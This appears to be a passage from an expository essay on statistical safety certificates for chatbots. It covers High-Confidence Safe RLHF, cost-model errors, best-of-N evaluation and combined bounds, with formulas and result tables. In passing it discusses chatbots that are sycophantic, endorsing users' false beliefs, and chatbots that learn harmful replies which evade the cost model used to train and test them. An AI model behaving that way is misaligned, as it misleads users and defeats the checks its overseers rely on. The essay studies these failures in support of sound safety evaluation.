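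Thomas and colleagues tested this on a simulation of type 1 diabetes, in which algorithms adjusted the rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal. A standard algorithm, whose objective included a penalty for low blood sugar, often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original rule with one to five months of data. A penalty gives weaker protection because it depends on the estimated harm, and with little data some harmful rules look harmless by chance.

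Importance weighting can underestimate a chatbot's harm rate because it counts replies missing from the log as harmless. The developer can avoid this by scoring each session 1 if it is free of the harm and 0 otherwise, then computing a lower bound on that score. Missing replies then count as harmful, so the bound stays valid.

The framework doesn't protect against behaviour that nobody thought to define, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. Meta could have used the framework to limit its chatbots' repeated goodbyes only if someone had anticipated them.

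### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to language models. The method begins with two sets of human judgements on pairs of replies, one about which reply is more helpful and the other about which is more harmful. The developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to each set, which gives a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm.

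The developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward while keeping its cost low. Safe RLHF, an earlier method by Dai and colleagues, requires the average cost to stay at or below a limit $\tau$. Chittepu and colleagues make the constraint deliberately pessimistic:

$$\bar C+K\,s_C\le\tau,$$

where $\bar C$ and $s_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost over recent replies. The factor $K$ combines the sampling margins for a training batch and for the later safety test, multiplied by 4 and 2 respectively. The extra caution is there because training checks the constraint again and again on the same data, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. With batches of 128 replies and a 10 percent error limit, $K$ would be about 0.5, so the average cost would have to stay half a standard deviation below the limit.

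Finally, the trained chatbot answers $m$ prompts that the developer has set aside. The cost model scores these replies, and the developer computes the upper bound

$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s_C}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t-test. The chatbot passes if $U\le\tau$. No importance weights are necessary, because the new chatbot writes the replies itself. With 4,000 test prompts and $\delta=0.1$, the margin is only about 2 percent of a standard deviation.

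This bound is approximate because it relies on treating the average cost as normally distributed. It also depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts after release. Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

The experiments covered three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The smallest went through the whole procedure 30 times at an error limit of 10 percent. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. Thirty trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the result narrowly supports the promised limit. But the pessimistic training had apparently kept every candidate within the limit by itself, so the experiment never showed the safety test rejecting a bad one.

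With a Llama model, they tried five increasingly strict limits, once each. Both methods' chatbots met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method's chatbot met −9 and −12. The extra caution didn't seem to make replies less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the new method's reply more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged the new method's reply less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

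### A guarantee about the cost model

The certificate bounds the average score from a learned cost model, so the developer still has to show that a low score means little harm. This is the same transfer problem as before, with the cost model as the proxy for harm.

Even the limit of zero is hard to interpret, because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. Safe RLHF gave zero a meaning by also training on labels marking each reply as harmful or not. Chittepu and colleagues left out this part of the training. A developer could avoid the problem by certifying that the new chatbot's average cost is below the old one's, because a constant added to every score cancels in the comparison.

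An average can also hide rare but serious harm. If 99 percent of replies have a cost of −10 and the other 1 percent have a cost of +50, the average is −9.4, which meets an upper limit of −9. A limit on the share of harmful replies would be easier to interpret.

Cost models also make mistakes. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, trained one directly on replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and compared its classifications with those of human experts. The model classified 786 of 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF chatbot as safe, but the experts judged 72 of these (9.2 percent) unsafe. It classified 898 of 1,000 replies from a chatbot trained with the new cost model as safe, and the experts judged 56 of these (6.2 percent) unsafe. A developer who used this model to certify that few replies are harmful would miss all of these unsafe replies. The error rate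 also differs between the two chatbots, so comparing their results would not cancel it out.

Safe RLHF's own cost model classified only 94 of the first chatbot's replies as safe, although the experts considered at least 714 safe. Pandit and colleagues give two explanations. First, the model's scores depend on words rather than meaning, so a refusal can score as unsafe because it contains the word "dangerous". Second, when people compare two harmless replies, they must still label one as more harmful, which can push that reply's score into the unsafe range. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on the same kind of comparisons, so it may have similar faults.

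Training makes these errors more dangerous because the same cost model is used to train and test the chatbot. If the chatbot has learned a style of harmful reply that the cost model fails to detect, testing it on new prompts won't reveal the problem. The tests in this line of work also concern harms such as crime, insults and breaches of privacy, so a polite reply that confirms a false belief about antibiotics could pass them all.

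Human readers could replace the cost model in the final test. If they read replies to 200 held-out prompts and found none harmful, the developer could claim with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 1.2 percent of replies are harmful by those readers' standards. This test is much smaller than one with 4,000 prompts, and its result has a clear meaning. But the readers still can't see what happened to the user afterwards.

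### Choosing by a score and certifying an outcome

A developer can also control harm without retraining the chatbot, by selecting the best of $N$ drafts. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) select the draft with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. They choose $\lambda$ on a small set of prompts so that the expected cost meets the limit. The limit still applies only to the cost model's scores.

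*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score to choose among $N$ drafts, but its certificate concerns an outcome $Y$ that the developer observed separately, such as whether the answer was correct. The log needs only one reply per prompt and that reply's outcome.

The importance weights are unusually simple here. Suppose a fraction $F$ of the old chatbot's replies to a prompt score lower than the logged reply, and ties don't occur. Best-of-$N$ selection would then show the logged reply

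$$w=N\,F^{\,N-1}$$

times as often as the old chatbot does. With four drafts, a reply that outscores 90 percent of the others gets a weight of 2.9, and a reply in the middle gets 0.5. To estimate $F$, the developer draws more replies to the same prompt and counts how many score lower. This requires no token probabilities, so it also works with models that return only text. No weight can exceed $N$.

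Schweisthal and colleagues combine these weights with predicted outcomes in a doubly robust estimate. For each $N$ they estimate the gain $\hat\Delta_N$ over using a single reply and compute the lower bound

$$L_N=\hat\Delta_N-c\,\frac{s_N}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s_N$ is the standard deviation of the individual estimates and $n$ is the number of logged prompts. They set $c$ high enough for the bounds at all values of $N$ to hold together with about 95 percent probability. The system uses the $N$ with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it keeps showing a single reply.

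They tested this rule on school mathematics problems, using three small chatbots and two reward models to score the answers. They used 3,973 problems to choose $N$, up to a maximum of 256, and revealed whether one answer to each problem was correct. They measured accuracy on 1,319 other problems. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single answer. The last column shows in how many of 100 runs the no-harm rule chose an $N$ that lowered accuracy.

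| Score | Chatbot | Always 256 drafts | Highest estimate | No-harm rule | Runs with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma 2B | +4.23 | +4.51 | +3.98 | 0% |
| OASST | Llama 3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 12% |
| OASST | Qwen 4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 | 14% |
| Skywork | Gemma 2B | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 | 0% |
| Skywork | Llama 3B | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 | 0% |
| Skywork | Qwen 4B | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 | 0% |

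With the OASST reward model, the average score of the selected answers kept rising with the number of drafts, $N$, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Gemma's accuracy rose by 4.84 points at a smaller $N$ but by only 4.23 at 256. Qwen did best with a single answer, so selecting among several lowered its accuracy. A developer who had certified the score would have chosen 256 drafts in every case.

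Under the no-harm rule, Qwen lost accuracy in 14 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent when the developer took the $N$ with the highest estimate. That is still well above the intended 5 percent. The guarantee holds only in the limit of a large log, and at 256 drafts the weights left an effective sample of about 25 problems. For Qwen with the OASST score, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 85 percent of the time.

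Allowing up to 512 drafts raised Qwen's share of runs with a loss to 33 percent. A simpler estimate that used the weights but no predictions lowered it to 1 percent at 256 drafts. However, with the better Skywork score, Qwen gained only 0.38 points under that estimate instead of 2.23. A developer would do better to rule out very large $N$ in advance. The formula for the weights gives an effective share of the log of about 44 percent with four drafts and 12 percent with 16.

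### What could replace the answer key

Mathematics suits this method because a developer can check every logged answer at once, and no reply can change which answer is correct. A poor score may cause the developer to miss an improvement, but it doesn't invalidate the certificate. The method gives no such protection when the outcome is a proxy. Schweisthal and colleagues list human preferences and clicks among the outcomes a developer could use, and a certificate based on those would again be about approval.

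Some conversations can be checked against something close to an answer key. In customer service, the company's records show whether a refund went through. For factual advice, an expert could check whether the chatbot had described the restaurant contract correctly. That check would count the chatbot's warning to the woman as a success even though she didn't welcome it. When someone asks whether to leave a job, there is no correct answer, and the best available measure may be a hindsight rating.

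The effects of companionship are harder still to certify. A developer could ask users about loneliness after a month, but their answers would reflect hundreds of replies. If the chatbot chose the best of four drafts at each of 20 turns, the weight of a single session could reach $4^{20}$, about a trillion. The method is more practical when the chatbot selects among drafts for only one important reply, such as the first answer to a question about a relationship. The weight then stays at or below 4, even if the developer measures the outcome weeks later.

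Using the old chatbot's outcomes also avoids some of the delay that makes calibration audits difficult. A company could wait six months once, then use the same log to compare different scores and numbers of drafts without testing any of them on users. It would have to correct for the number of options it compared. The log would lose most of its value when the company replaced the underlying model, because the simple formula for the weights requires the drafts to come from the model that produced the log.

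### Several bounds in one certificate

No single outcome covers everything that can go wrong, so a developer might combine bounds on approval, sycophancy, hindsight ratings and harm to a vulnerable group. To make all $K$ bounds hold together with 95 percent probability, the developer can divide the 5 percent error equally among them, as in the correction for a choice among $K$ candidates. Each Hoeffding margin then grows by a factor of

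$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/0.05)}{\ln(1/0.05)}}.$$

For four measures, each bound gets an error probability of 1.25 percent and its margin widens by 21 percent. The developer would need 46 percent more sessions to restore the original margin. The margin grows slowly as measures are added, and is 33 percent wider than the original for ten measures and 59 percent wider for a hundred.

The amount of data for each measure matters far more. In this example, the developer has 10,000 logged sessions and weights of up to 5. One user in 20 later gives a hindsight rating, and the vulnerable group makes up 2 percent of users. The developer measures sycophancy by having the new chatbot answer one stored prompt from each session and having a grader mark whether the old and new replies endorse a false belief. This comparison needs no weights. All four measures run from 0 to 1, and the margins apply to the difference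 between the two chatbots.

| Measure | Sessions with data | Margin for one bound | Margin for one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 10,000 | 0.061 | 0.074 |
| Sycophancy rate | 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| Hindsight rating | 500 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Harm in the vulnerable group | 200 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

This certificate would have blocked the release of the sycophantic chatbot from the earlier example. That chatbot still passes on approval, with an estimated gain of 0.10 and a lower bound of 0.026, but it endorsed mistaken beliefs in 18 percent of all sessions, up from 6 percent. With a perfect grader, the upper bound on that increase would be about 0.15, which is above any sensible limit.

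The developer must also decide how much worse each measure may get. If the rule required proof of no decline, a chatbot that leaves hindsight ratings unchanged would fail at least 95 percent of the time, because its lower bound would fall below zero. The developer therefore has to accept a small possible loss, such as 0.05. With the hindsight margin at 0.33, a chatbot with an estimated improvement of 0.25 would still fail, because its lower bound would be −0.08.

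If the developer only needs to decide whether to release, and requires every measure to pass, they don't have to divide the allowed error among the measures. If the new chatbot harms the vulnerable group more than the limit allows, it can pass only if the bound for that group is wrong, which happens at most 5 percent of the time, however many other tests it must pass. The developer has to divide the error only to claim that all the published bounds are true together.

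Neither approach makes up for scarce data on the vulnerable group. Even without dividing the error, the developer would need about 750,000 sessions in total to reduce that group's margin to 0.05.
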